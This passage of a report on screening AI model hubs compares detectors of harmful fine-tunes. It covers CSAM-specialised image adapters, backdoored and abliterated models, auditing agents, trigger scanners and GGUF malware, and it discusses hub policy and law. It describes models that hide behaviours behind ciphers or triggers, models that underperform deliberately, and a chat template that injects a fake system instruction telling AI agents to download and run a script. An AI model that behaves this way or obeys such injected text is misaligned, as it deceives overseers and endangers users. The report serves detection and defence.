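The left side is the change that the adapter makes to the internal activity. On the right, vec(Δ) lists all the entries in the update, and J, the Jacobian, gives how much the activity changes as each weight changes. In the two-weight example, J is (4, 1). Probing counts each entry according to its effect on the computation, while a classifier that takes raw weights as input starts by treating every entry as equally important.

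The approximation also makes probing a model and reading its weights more alike than the argument about computation suggests. The average of J over the noise arrays depends only on the base model, so for small updates, probing is a way of reading the weights, with the base model determining which of them matter. Larger updates can also interact with one another and with the base weights, and only running the model captures those effects.

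### Recognising the content or the dataset

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on material they could lawfully use. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, in experiments covering Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. They randomized the rank, learning rate, training length and number of images so that none of these would indicate which kind of images an adapter was trained on. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the raw weights, after compressing each layer to 256 numbers by random projection.

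Both methods were almost perfect when the test adapters came from the same image datasets as the training adapters. This somewhat weakens the argument about computation, because the possible training lengths were 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and an adapter trained for one step can hardly have become specialised in anything. The classifiers were apparently detecting that an adapter had been trained on pornography, whether or not it could produce any. This matches Suriyakumar and colleagues' definition of harmful specialisation, which depends on an adapter's training data rather than on what it computes.

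A harder test used one ordinary dataset and one pornographic dataset that had been left out of training. Raw weights did better than probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev but worse on SDXL.

Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted to explain why classifiers trained on raw weights had twice scored best, so they tested whether each method could tell which of two datasets an adapter had been trained on. A method that responds only to content should be able to tell pornography from ordinary images, but not one ordinary dataset from another. Gaussian probing behaved this way on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, where its accuracy was close to chance when the two datasets were of the same kind. The raw-weight classifiers could separate almost any pair. The researchers conclude that these classifiers had scored higher by recognising datasets, and that their advantage would not last on a real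 hub.

The pairwise test shows that raw weights contain a lot of information about the dataset. It is weaker evidence about why raw weights won, because a classifier cannot recognise a dataset it has never seen. To succeed on the omitted datasets, it must have used something they shared with other datasets of the same kind, which could have been their content or a superficial feature, such as the image quality typical of pornographic videos. Datasets of the same kind also differ in content, since one may contain paintings and another photographs of everyday scenes, so a method that can't tell them apart may be discarding useful information. The probes did seem to carry some information about the dataset on SDXL, where they beat raw weights.

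### Adapters from Civitai and illegal adapters

Training settings were a more obvious problem among real uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, roughly half of them sexual. The sexual adapters had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and twice the median learning rate. Classifiers based on probing and on raw weights had AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.920, but a classifier that used only the size of each layer's update did equally well. The raw-weight classifier was probably relying on size too.

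They then rescaled every layer's update to the same size and tested the original classifiers again. The AUROC fell to 0.832 for raw weights and rose to 0.943 for probing. The margin of error for raw weights grew to ±0.095, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Rescaling a layer's update also changes how strongly it acts, so the rescaled adapters may not have produced the same images. Still, the experiment shows that it is risky to let a classifier use size when size happens to differ between two groups of uploaders. A weight-only method can avoid this by discarding size, as Africa and colleagues' leading singular vector does.

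The last experiment used adapters specialised in CSAM, which had to remain with organisations authorised to hold them. It tested 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, and the ordinary adapters used for comparison again came from Civitai. Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter. It mislabelled fewer than 1 percent of the ordinary adapters as CSAM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.2 percent on FLUX.1-dev, where the researchers could use only four noise arrays per adapter. The AUROC for raw weights was between 0.68 and 0.87.

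Of the experiments on detecting harmful uploads, this one comes closest to what a hub needs because it used the real target rather than a proxy. But the samples are small. Finding all 18 adapters is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 15 percent, and finding all 74 with up to about 4 percent. The illegal adapters also came from different sources than the benign ones, so the classifier may have learned something about the sources, the same weakness the researchers had found in raw weights. They describe the result as evidence that the groups can be separated in this data, and do not claim near-perfect detection on a hub.

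About 2 to 4 percent of the adult adapters were also classified as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of these may really have been trained on CSAM, in which case the classification was correct. Without further investigation, the false positive rate for adult adapters remains unknown.

A screener can run a model and still miss some changes. Some adapters alter only the text encoder, the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. In the controlled experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes in the image-making part missed these adapters completely. Adding probes in the text encoder raised the true positive rate by 28 percentage points.

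### Weights and activations on the same adapters

Africa and colleagues compared Gaussian probing with their own weight-only method, which uses the leading singular vectors, on benign adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Probing had the higher AUROC on the seven-subject test, at 0.986 against 0.976. The weight-only method did better on the narrower tests, with 0.993 against 0.967 for the apparent age of faces and 0.987 against 0.860 for groups of animals and plants.

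The two methods also made different mistakes. Probing was better at recognising birds, scenes and textures, while weights were better at age, objects and land seen from above. Combining them raised the AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995. Averaged over the seven subjects, the share of adapters assigned to the right subject was 74 percent with weights, 82 percent with probing and about 90 percent with the best combinations. One combination used the answer with the higher confidence, which came from the weights for 52 percent of the adapters.

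These results make it hard to argue that weights are inherently worse evidence than activity recorded by probing. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared probing with a crude compression of the raw weights, and a better-chosen measurement of the weights removed most of the difference. The comparison may be slightly unfair to probing, because Africa and colleagues recorded activity from only one part of the model, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues found that combining several layers works better. No published test compares the two methods on illegal adapters. For now, the practical difference is that probing needs a graphics processor and a full set of denoising steps for every adapter, while computing the singular vectors takes only some linear algebra on an ordinary processor.

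### Harmful-request tests and auditing agents

Language models are easier to test because a hub can usually ask them harmful questions lawfully. Standard test suites such as HEx-PHI measure harmful compliance directly. These tests work well on models that have simply had their refusals removed, such as the uncensored Llama fine-tune that passed Messenger's check of internal activity.

Safety benchmarks work much less well on models designed to hide what they can do. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studied eight attacks on services that let customers fine-tune a company's model. One attack taught the model to answer harmful requests only when they arrived in a cipher, and another taught it to write insecure code only when given a trigger. Most of the resulting models seemed fairly safe when tested in plain English on the harmful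 requests in HEx-PHI, but were dangerous when the prompts included the cipher or trigger.

Their detector is an auditing agent, a language model that uses a set of tools to investigate another model and then scores that model's risk from 0 to 10. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, audited each of the eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes 20 times. With all its tools, it detected harmful fine-tuning in 56.2 percent of audits at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

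| Tools available to the agent | Detected at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI only | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Questioning the fine-tune and its base only | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data, questioning and a tailored HEx-PHI | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

A hub doesn't have the training data, so only the first two rows apply to it. The data allowed the agent to learn the cipher from a few examples and then use it to ask for bomb-making instructions. Without the data, the agent's free questioning was hardly better than guessing. Egler and colleagues designed the agent for companies that see their customers' data, so its weak results without that data are not a failure of the method, but the 56.2 percent is not an estimate of how well it would work for hubs.

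The false positive rate is also uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of only five benign models, so 1 percent means one false alarm. The agent often gave harmless models high scores, sometimes for understandable reasons. A fine-tune for Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and the agent concluded that a model trained on protein data was spreading false medical information. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and a persistent auditor can get almost any model to misbehave.

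Agents do better when they know there is something to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the models with hidden behaviours on which Shenoy and colleagues later tested their introspection adapter. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model but not see its training data. With ten guesses per model, it identified the hidden behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. The most useful extra tool had another language model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. The introspection adapter reached 59 percent but required hundreds of specially trained fine-tunes.

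On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tools. The false positive rate is unknown because the collection has no benign models and the agent was told to look for a planted behaviour. Newer models would probably make better auditors than the two in these studies, but they would still have to find the input that triggers a backdoor.

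### Searching for unknown triggers

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests image adapters by trying every token in the vocabulary, which addresses the usual objection to running an upload, that nobody knows the trigger. In the simple model ΔW = γwaᵀ, the adapter responds strongly to any input that matches the cue a. If the trigger appears often in the training prompts, the cue comes to resemble the model's internal representation of the trigger. TokenScanner puts each token into four short prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the adapter's update responds. It then divides the total response to the five strongest tokens by the total for the strongest twenty. The ratio is 0.25 if the adapter responds equally to all twenty, and it approaches 1 if it responds much more strongly to a few than to the rest. For adapters that change the text encoder,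 the scanner also looks for the token whose representation moved furthest.

The scan skips the denoising steps and takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds per adapter. It detected 96.6 percent of 840 backdoored adapters and flagged 11 percent of 840 popular public ones. A stricter threshold lowered these rates to 84.3 and 5.2 percent. One of the trigger's tokens was among the top five candidates for 99.4 percent of the backdoored adapters, so a moderator would have specific tokens to test.

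Trying every token works partly because a piece of a longer trigger has usually been enough to set off the backdoor. An attacker could train a language model to ignore these partial triggers, and a scanner would then have to search billions of billions of possible phrases again. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner instead tries to extract the trigger from the model itself. It samples text from a suspect model, which may repeat poisoned training examples, and then looks for recurring phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 20 percent.

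This depends on the model having memorised the trigger well enough to repeat it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one was related to the subject. Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with a similar method, in which the suspect model writes the user's side of the conversation. One of their models gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. When writing as a user, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then discovered the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model, while the behaviour was rarely discovered through ordinary chat.

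Reading the weights may sometimes be the easier way to find a hidden rule. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of the weight change, without running the upload. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the rule correctly in all 40. But the backdoors all redirected web addresses in a similar way, so the test was narrower than Egler and colleagues'.

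### Hidden behaviour and harmless habits

A model may also behave well because it is being tested. Shenoy and colleagues describe an earlier exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained models to underperform deliberately and another team tried to identify them. Ten methods failed to do so reliably, including prompting, reading internal activity and further training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a small part of the suspect model on an unwanted behaviour and using how quickly it learns as a clue to whether the behaviour was already there. The tester has to guess the behaviour first, which is easier for a company worried about a particular risk than for a hub.

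Weak contamination can also escape detection. In one experiment in *CANARY*, researchers fine-tuned a model on data that included some harmful medical advice. A test of the model's answers to 30 prompts did not detect the harm until the advice made up 7.5 percent of the data.

Output tests can also mistake a harmless behavior for a planted one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) checks for words that an upload uses far more often than its base model does. It flagged one or two of 48 clean models in each of three runs, and most of the false alarms came from one model trained on a task in which nearly every correct answer contains the word "record". Without information about the task, the test could not distinguish this from deliberate bias.

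### What it costs to run every upload

Egler and colleagues estimate that a basic audit, in which the auditor can question the model and see its training data, takes several minutes and costs about $1. That is less than 1 percent of the average $120 they paid for each fine-tune, so a company selling fine-tuning could easily add it to the customer's bill. A hub usually charges nothing for an upload. At this price, auditing Hugging Face's two million public models once would cost roughly $2 million, excluding the hardware to run them. A large company could afford this, but without training data the audit would miss most well-hidden attacks. Testing each upload with a fixed set of harmful requests is cheaper and would catch the many uploads whose harmful behaviour isn't hidden.

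None of these language-model tests helps with CSAM, because the hub can't lawfully look at the output. The hub has to choose between Gaussian probing and reading the weights, and the only direct evidence that either works comes from the 126 illegal adapters that Suriyakumar and colleagues studied.

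## The case for relying on labels, reports and platform rules

All the detectors described so far look for training that an uploader might want to hide, but thousands of uploaders openly put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in a model's name so that people searching for such models will find them. For these uploads, a hub mainly needs to decide whether to host them and to have enough staff to enforce that decision. This is the main argument for putting rules before detectors.

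### Models that advertise what they are

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Heretic is also the name of a tool that removes refusals. In May, WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, had counted over 6,000 abliterated models alone, about ten times the roughly 600 in 2024. The July and May counts use different definitions, so they don't show how many models people added between those months.

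Many of these models are probably copies. At the repackaging rate that 10a Labs measured, the 6,500 models would come from about 1,900 originals, so moderators would have far fewer than 6,500 separate decisions to make.

Hugging Face does remove some of these models. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a language model with public weights, that a user called Audnai had described as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that several similar models stayed online. Audnai still offered an "unrestricted" version of a model called Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. Another user offered a version of GLM-5.3 advertised as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claimed that it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what somebody types) in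 tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

These models matter because the base model is capable. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a benchmark of terrorist misuse that found almost no guardrails on abliterated models.

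### What Hugging Face's policy forbids

Two rules in Hugging Face's content policy could apply to these models. One prohibits "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices," and the other prohibits content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code." ConductAtlas, a service that archives platform policies, reproduces both in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

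The first rule depends on what somebody designed the model to do. A model without refusals will help write ransomware, but it will also answer medical questions or write violent fiction that the original would have declined. Stokel-Walker says the difficulty is distinguishing an unrestricted tool from one intended for attacks. The second rule, read literally, could cover almost any good coding model, since most can write something malicious if the user disguises the request. If it depends instead on the uploader's purpose, it is much the same as the first rule.

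The terms on sexual material are clearer. They prohibit "Underage nudity or any sexual Content involving minors" and sexual content "created without explicit consent", as ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* records. The difference comes from the policy's focus on consent, which Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* applies both to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. A model that makes nude images of a named actress plainly violates her consent. Consent is much less useful for judging a chatbot that will answer any question, because there may be no particular person whose consent is missing.

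Hugging Face could remove abliterated models without rewriting the policy. According to ConductAtlas, a clause lets the company moderate content outside the listed categories case by case, and sets no criteria for doing so. The 6,500 models therefore remain because Hugging Face has either chosen not to use that power or not yet decided whether to.

GitHub has a similar problem with code for making deepfakes and explains its moderation decisions in more detail. Under GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, moderators consider how a project is configured and marketed, its README, the outside sites it links to and the support its maintainers give. Such context can expose a harmful upload with an innocent name. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of a young actress. Its file name didn't mention pornography, but the uploader had stored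 it in a directory with many models that were clearly for pornographic use.

An uploader can change all this context without modifying the weights. The table shows how three possible rules would treat one set of abliterated weights under three descriptions.

| Rule | Advertised for cyberattacks | Labelled "abliterated" only | Presented as a recipe assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove models advertised for attacks | Removed | Stays | Stays |
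| Remove all models advertised as lacking refusals | Removed | Removed | Stays |
| Remove models that comply with harmful requests in a test | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The first rule is roughly consistent with what happened to Audnai's model in October, although Hugging Face did not apply it to the other models advertised for attacks. It mainly encourages uploaders to write blander descriptions. The second would remove far more models, but it would also give uploaders a reason to stop labelling them. The labels are accurate now partly because uploaders lose nothing by being honest. A hub that banned every labelled model without testing the unlabelled ones would lose some of its best information about what it hosts.

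### The dispute over legitimate uses

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine". He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese news report on the same dispute. Weidmann is not a neutral source, and his claim about demand is difficult to check because download counts don't show who downloaded a model or why.

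Security work is the best example of a legitimate use. People investigating an attack have to work with malicious code, stolen passwords and the attacker's commands, which a cautious model may refuse to discuss. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

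Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help defenders look for vulnerabilities, but he calls Hugging Face's collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He acknowledges that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that is different from letting anyone download a finished model. He wants a conversation with Hugging Face about its hosting policy.

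His distinction matters most for the largest models. Anyone with a home computer and a free tool can edit a small model, so removing an edited copy from a hub changes little. Editing one of the largest takes expensive hardware, and a ready-made copy saves users that expense, especially if somebody has also compressed it. A hub could reasonably be stricter about abliterated versions of the most capable models than about the thousands of small ones, although nobody in this dispute proposes such a rule.

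何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor who works on ethics and games technology, opposes the models. She thinks that their potential benefits don't outweigh the risks, and that nobody can control a model after its release. The second point is true, but it applies first to the developer who published the base weights, since anyone can then remove the refusals. For a hub, it is mostly a reason to decide quickly, because a model that moderators remove after a month has already been on other people's computers for weeks.

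Andrew Arditi, whose research established the basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". Stokel-Walker describes him as looking for a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions, by researching how to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. Such a model might analyse malware for a security company but still refuse to help with a bomb. This would meet many of the legitimate needs that Weidmann describes, but hubs would still have to decide what to do about the models that people are already uploading.

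### Gates, reports and takedowns

Hugging Face has several tools milder than deleting a model. One is gating, which makes users accept conditions before they can download the files. Audnai's remaining abliterated GLM-5.3 has such a gate. But the uploader sets it up, so it restricts access only as much as the uploader wants. If the hub controlled the gate, it could ask users for evidence of security work and record who downloaded the model. Those records would also provide the missing information about demand.

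Another tool, the "Not For All Audiences" tag, warns users about violent or sexual content. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists it alongside a flagging feature, monitoring of discussion boards, and licences that restrict how people may use a model. Such a licence is unlikely to deter someone who downloads a model to commit a crime.

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writing a description. The site then opens a public discussion, where the uploader can reply and others can see how the hub treats complaints. Reports about individual comments go to the moderation team instead. A public report is a poor way to flag a model that produces child sexual abuse material, because it tells every visitor what the model can do.

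Reports also depend on someone noticing the harm and wanting to stop it. Users of a backdoored model probably won't notice the backdoor, and people who deliberately download an adapter for generating illegal images have no reason to report it.

If moderators uphold a complaint, they can disable access to the content or suspend the account. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* explains that an uploader who disagrees can write to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body. The policy also requires users, before they upload, to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas files this clause under duties on Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. The clause also relies on uploaders to do the checking, and in the worst cases they are the offenders.

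Enforcement has been uneven for years. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A co-founder who removed one of them cited the site's ban on impersonation without consent. Models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice stayed online. A better detector would not have helped, because the rule was clear and both sets of models were obviously labeled.

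When a hub enforces a rule consistently, users can move the banned models to another hub, as happened with Civitai. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media later found them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

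These models were technically easy to screen for. Civitai had the files and knew which rule they broke, so it could have given Hugging Face a list of cryptographic hashes to identify every unaltered copy when it was uploaded. The comparison of weight updates described earlier could have caught many of the altered copies. But neither method would have worked unless the hubs agreed on which models to refuse. Civitai's ban also suggests that pressure from payment firms can lead a hub to act, since the company had hosted these models for a long time before its payment processors objected.

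### Deepfake tools that the hub itself runs

A hub has much more control over models that run on its own servers. On Hugging Face, these models run in hosted applications called Spaces, which people use in a browser without downloading anything. The operator can inspect every request and image and can refuse to return a result, so Spaces are probably what the hub is best placed to moderate.

In the summer of 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the models behind Hugging Face's highest-ranked image-editing Spaces for its report *Unmoderated by Design*. Researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and plainly asked it to show her topless. Seven of the top nine complied, according to Stan (2026), *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Only 3 percent of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of moderating their output.

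The test was small, with only nine tools and one prompt, and the site ranked the tools by its default measure of relevance, so they were not necessarily the nine most used. AI Forensics also monitored users' requests and found that 73 percent were sexual. Of those, 83 percent (about 61 percent of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7 percent of the sexual requests involved a minor.

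These findings are a problem for weight screening as well as for Hugging Face. A general image editor may undress people because its developer never trained it to refuse. A detector that looked for harmful training in such a model would correctly find none, but the model would still produce the images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had already argued that research was neglecting the models and repositories behind such images.

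The political response focused on moderation. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a senator asked Hugging Face what review it applied before a Space became public. The senator also quoted an AI Forensics researcher, who argued that the company was still responsible for predictable results even if it lacked the "means or will to moderate".

Hugging Face may soon have more resources for safety work. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) gives no date for completing the sale. In it, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would remain open to models from every developer and named safety and model evaluation among the areas Nvidia could help improve.

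By then the site had more than three million models. Giving each of them the basic audit that Egler and colleagues priced would cost about 0.02 percent of the purchase price, excluding hardware, so lack of money would be a weak excuse for not testing at least the most-downloaded models. Nvidia also supplies many open models and sells the chips that run them, so it has commercial reasons to keep the hub permissive as well as a reputation to protect.

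### What file scanners look for

Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download a model, according to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*. Such scanners examine the file as software. They often check files in Pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python may run those instructions when the file is loaded, so scanners search for calls that could start a program or open a network connection.

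*Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes goober2, whose uploader used Pickle to hide code that tried to open a reverse shell, a connection through which a remote attacker can control the computer. About 20 percent of the models flagged in that investigation opened a reverse shell. The code would have been just as dangerous with an ordinary model.

Newer model formats store numbers instead of executable objects, but attackers have found other places to hide malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, all in the GGUF format that people use to run language models on their own computers. They had 2,428 downloads in total. The title overstates the number of victims by counting each download as one, since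 a person can download a model several times and never run the malware.

The attackers used two parts of the file. The first was the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. In one group of models, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template add a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The user never saw this text in the chat window.

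The second hiding place is the end of the file. A GGUF file begins with a header that lists where each block of weights starts and ends, and software that loads the model ignores anything after the last block. A scanner can detect added data by subtracting the position where the last block ends from the length of the file. If the weights start at byte 10,000 and the last block ends 4,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 4,010,000 bytes long. If it is 4,610,000 bytes long, somebody has added 600,000 bytes that the model doesn't need.

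An uploader called Mir2k published two uncensored models with a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote access, placed after the last block of weights. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed both chat templates so that the models would start every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran it, the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. A scan at upload would have found only a harmless template, so hubs have to scan again after every change.

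Düzgün's tool can remove the malware and rebuild the file with the weights unchanged. The cleaned Mir2k models would still be uncensored and would answer harmful requests as readily as before. Removing a model's refusals adds no code to the file, so the scan found only five malicious repositories on a site that had hosted more than 6,500 openly uncensored models in July.

A model with a poisoned template misbehaves on a hidden phrase, just as a backdoored model does, but an attacker can build one without changing the original weights. A detector that reads only the weights would miss it. A hub needs to check both the weights and the template, and checking the template takes little extra work because it is a short text.

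None of these accounts of file scanning describes a check on how training changed a model. In the paper that proposed the age detector, Africa and colleagues report that public hubs typically rely on model cards, tags, user reports and inspection of outputs. The public sources reviewed here contain no evidence that Hugging Face or Civitai screens weights for behaviour, though either could be testing such a system without announcing it.

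### How much an uploader's records reveal

The same paper contains the best evidence on how useful labels are for image adapters. Africa and colleagues collected the model cards and embedded file records of 63,288 adapters from one large platform. The card identified the base model's family for 98 percent of them, a far higher share than for models in general, most of which don't name a parent. A hub could therefore choose the right detector for nearly all of these adapters from the card alone.

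The training records for the adapters are much less detailed, and depend mainly on the software used. One program, used for 21 percent of the adapters, saves a detailed record that includes the learning rate, information about the image dataset and how often each trigger word appeared in the captions. A second program, used for 45 percent, saves little more than the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word. The remaining third came from a mixture of software.

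For the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, the researchers looked for settings that could help to hide a backdoor:

| Setting in the training record | Share of adapters |
|---|---|
| Text encoder trained as well | 49.5% |
| Rare trigger word | 12.4% |
| Rare trigger word on a minority of the images | 1.9% |
| Regularisation, which preserves the model's ordinary behaviour | 1.6% |
| Rare trigger word and regularisation together | 0.2% |

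The last row represents 22 adapters. Even these may not be backdoored, because people also use rare words and regularisation to teach an image generator about their own dog without changing how it draws other dogs. Half of the adapters have the most common setting in the table, so flagging that setting would be useless. Africa and colleagues conclude that obvious backdoors of this kind are rare in their sample. The records can't show how common hidden backdoors are, because someone who wanted to hide one could delete the record or use software that doesn't save records.

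The basic weakness of all this information is that the uploader controls the name, the card and the tags, and can edit the training record without affecting how the adapter works. A label that admits to something harmful is still fairly good evidence, since few people would describe a harmless model as uncensored, although Mir2k may have chosen uncensored models as bait. A description such as "watercolour style" is weak evidence, because honest and dishonest uploaders would both write it.

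Hubs could still make more use of these training records than they seem to now. They could require one with every adapter and compare it with the file. The rank and the list of changed matrices are visible in the weights, and Africa and colleagues could read them for more than 91 percent of the adapters. The comparison would catch a record that gives rank 16 for a rank-64 adapter, for example. But moderators most need to verify the description of the training images, and no such simple comparison can confirm it.

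### Which laws apply to a model hub

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for users is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor what users store, and Article 16 requires a way for anyone to report illegal content. These rules fit Hugging Face's existing system of reports and takedowns. They don't require it to screen weights, but Article 7 lets companies look for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith without losing their protection from liability, so Hugging Face would not lose that protection merely by screening.

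The Act covers content that is illegal under another law. A chatbot isn't illegal merely because it lacks refusals, so the hub decides what to do about abliterated models. Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material are illegal, so the Act covers them. After the AI Forensics report, France's high commissioner for children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police portal for illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

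The United States sets a stricter deadline, but its law is narrower. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours (CaraComp, *Deepfake Nudes*, 2026). The duty covers images and videos and begins when the person depicted reports them. It could apply to a sample picture on a model's page, but an adapter that can produce thousands of such pictures is not itself an image or video. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) criticises this law and similar ones in France and Australia for taking effect only after someone has found a depiction.

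Shultz also gives some evidence of how well such laws protect people. An audit of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU found 138 women and nine men who appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it on websites. Rates were no lower in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes. Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement. Countries with a worse problem may also have legislated sooner, or a national law may have little effect on websites abroad.

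In July 2026 the EU was close to banning apps that digitally undress people. According to Stan, AI Forensics objected that such a ban could miss the tools it targets, because they don't have to be apps and many are available from Hugging Face. Whether the ban would cover a hub may depend on whether the hub only stores a model or also runs it as a Space.

Britain's new offence, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, is the most direct because it covers supplying the model itself. Once it is in force, a hub that knowingly hosts an adapter designed to produce child sexual abuse images could be prosecuted. Because the model must be "designed" for this purpose, the offence does not target a general image generator that an offender could misuse. It does cover an adapter trained to produce such images, even if nobody has yet used it to make one.

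This makes it more important to settle what a detector's flag means in law. Under the Digital Services Act, a user's report gives the host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A classifier's score alone would probably not meet that standard, but the hub could treat it as a reason to investigate. A moderator can investigate a suspected backdoor or an unlabelled uncensored model by running the upload. In many places, however, a moderator can't lawfully run an adapter that may produce child abuse images, so the hub has to remove the file based on the score or pass it to an organisation with the authority to test it.

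## Do weight detectors recognise harm or only how an adapter was trained?

A detector can separate harmful adapters from benign ones perfectly without measuring anything related to harm. If the researchers trained the two groups at different ranks, on different datasets or by different methods, the detector may have learned that difference (a confound) instead. Pitzalis and colleagues tested for this confound by running their detector, Z-PEFT, on attacks and adapter types missing from its training data. Lelle repeated a detection experiment on other base models and at other ranks. In both cases the weights contained signs of poisoned training, but those signs depended so much on how the adapter was made that the detector often failed on adapters made differently.

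### How a confound produces a good score

Suppose a researcher makes 50 benign adapters at rank 16 and 50 backdoored ones at rank 64. A program that counts non-zero singular values will give every backdoored adapter a higher score than every benign one, for an AUROC of 1.0. If both ranks are instead equally common in both groups, the same program's AUROC is 0.5.

A partial confound is harder to notice. If 80 percent of harmful adapters have rank 64 and the rest have rank 16, while benign adapters have the opposite proportions, a detector that uses only rank can look moderately good. In a random pair of one harmful and one benign adapter, the harmful one has the higher rank 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, and the ranks are equal 32 percent of the time. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Comparing only adapters of equal rank reveals the confound, because every pair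 is then a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

Such confounds have already appeared in this field. Paul's classifier failed on adapters made by a method it had not seen, and Suriyakumar and colleagues' raw-weight classifiers could distinguish almost any two image datasets. Rank is the easiest confound to check because anyone can read it from the file. The learning rate, number of training steps and random seed also affect the weights but cannot be read directly from them.

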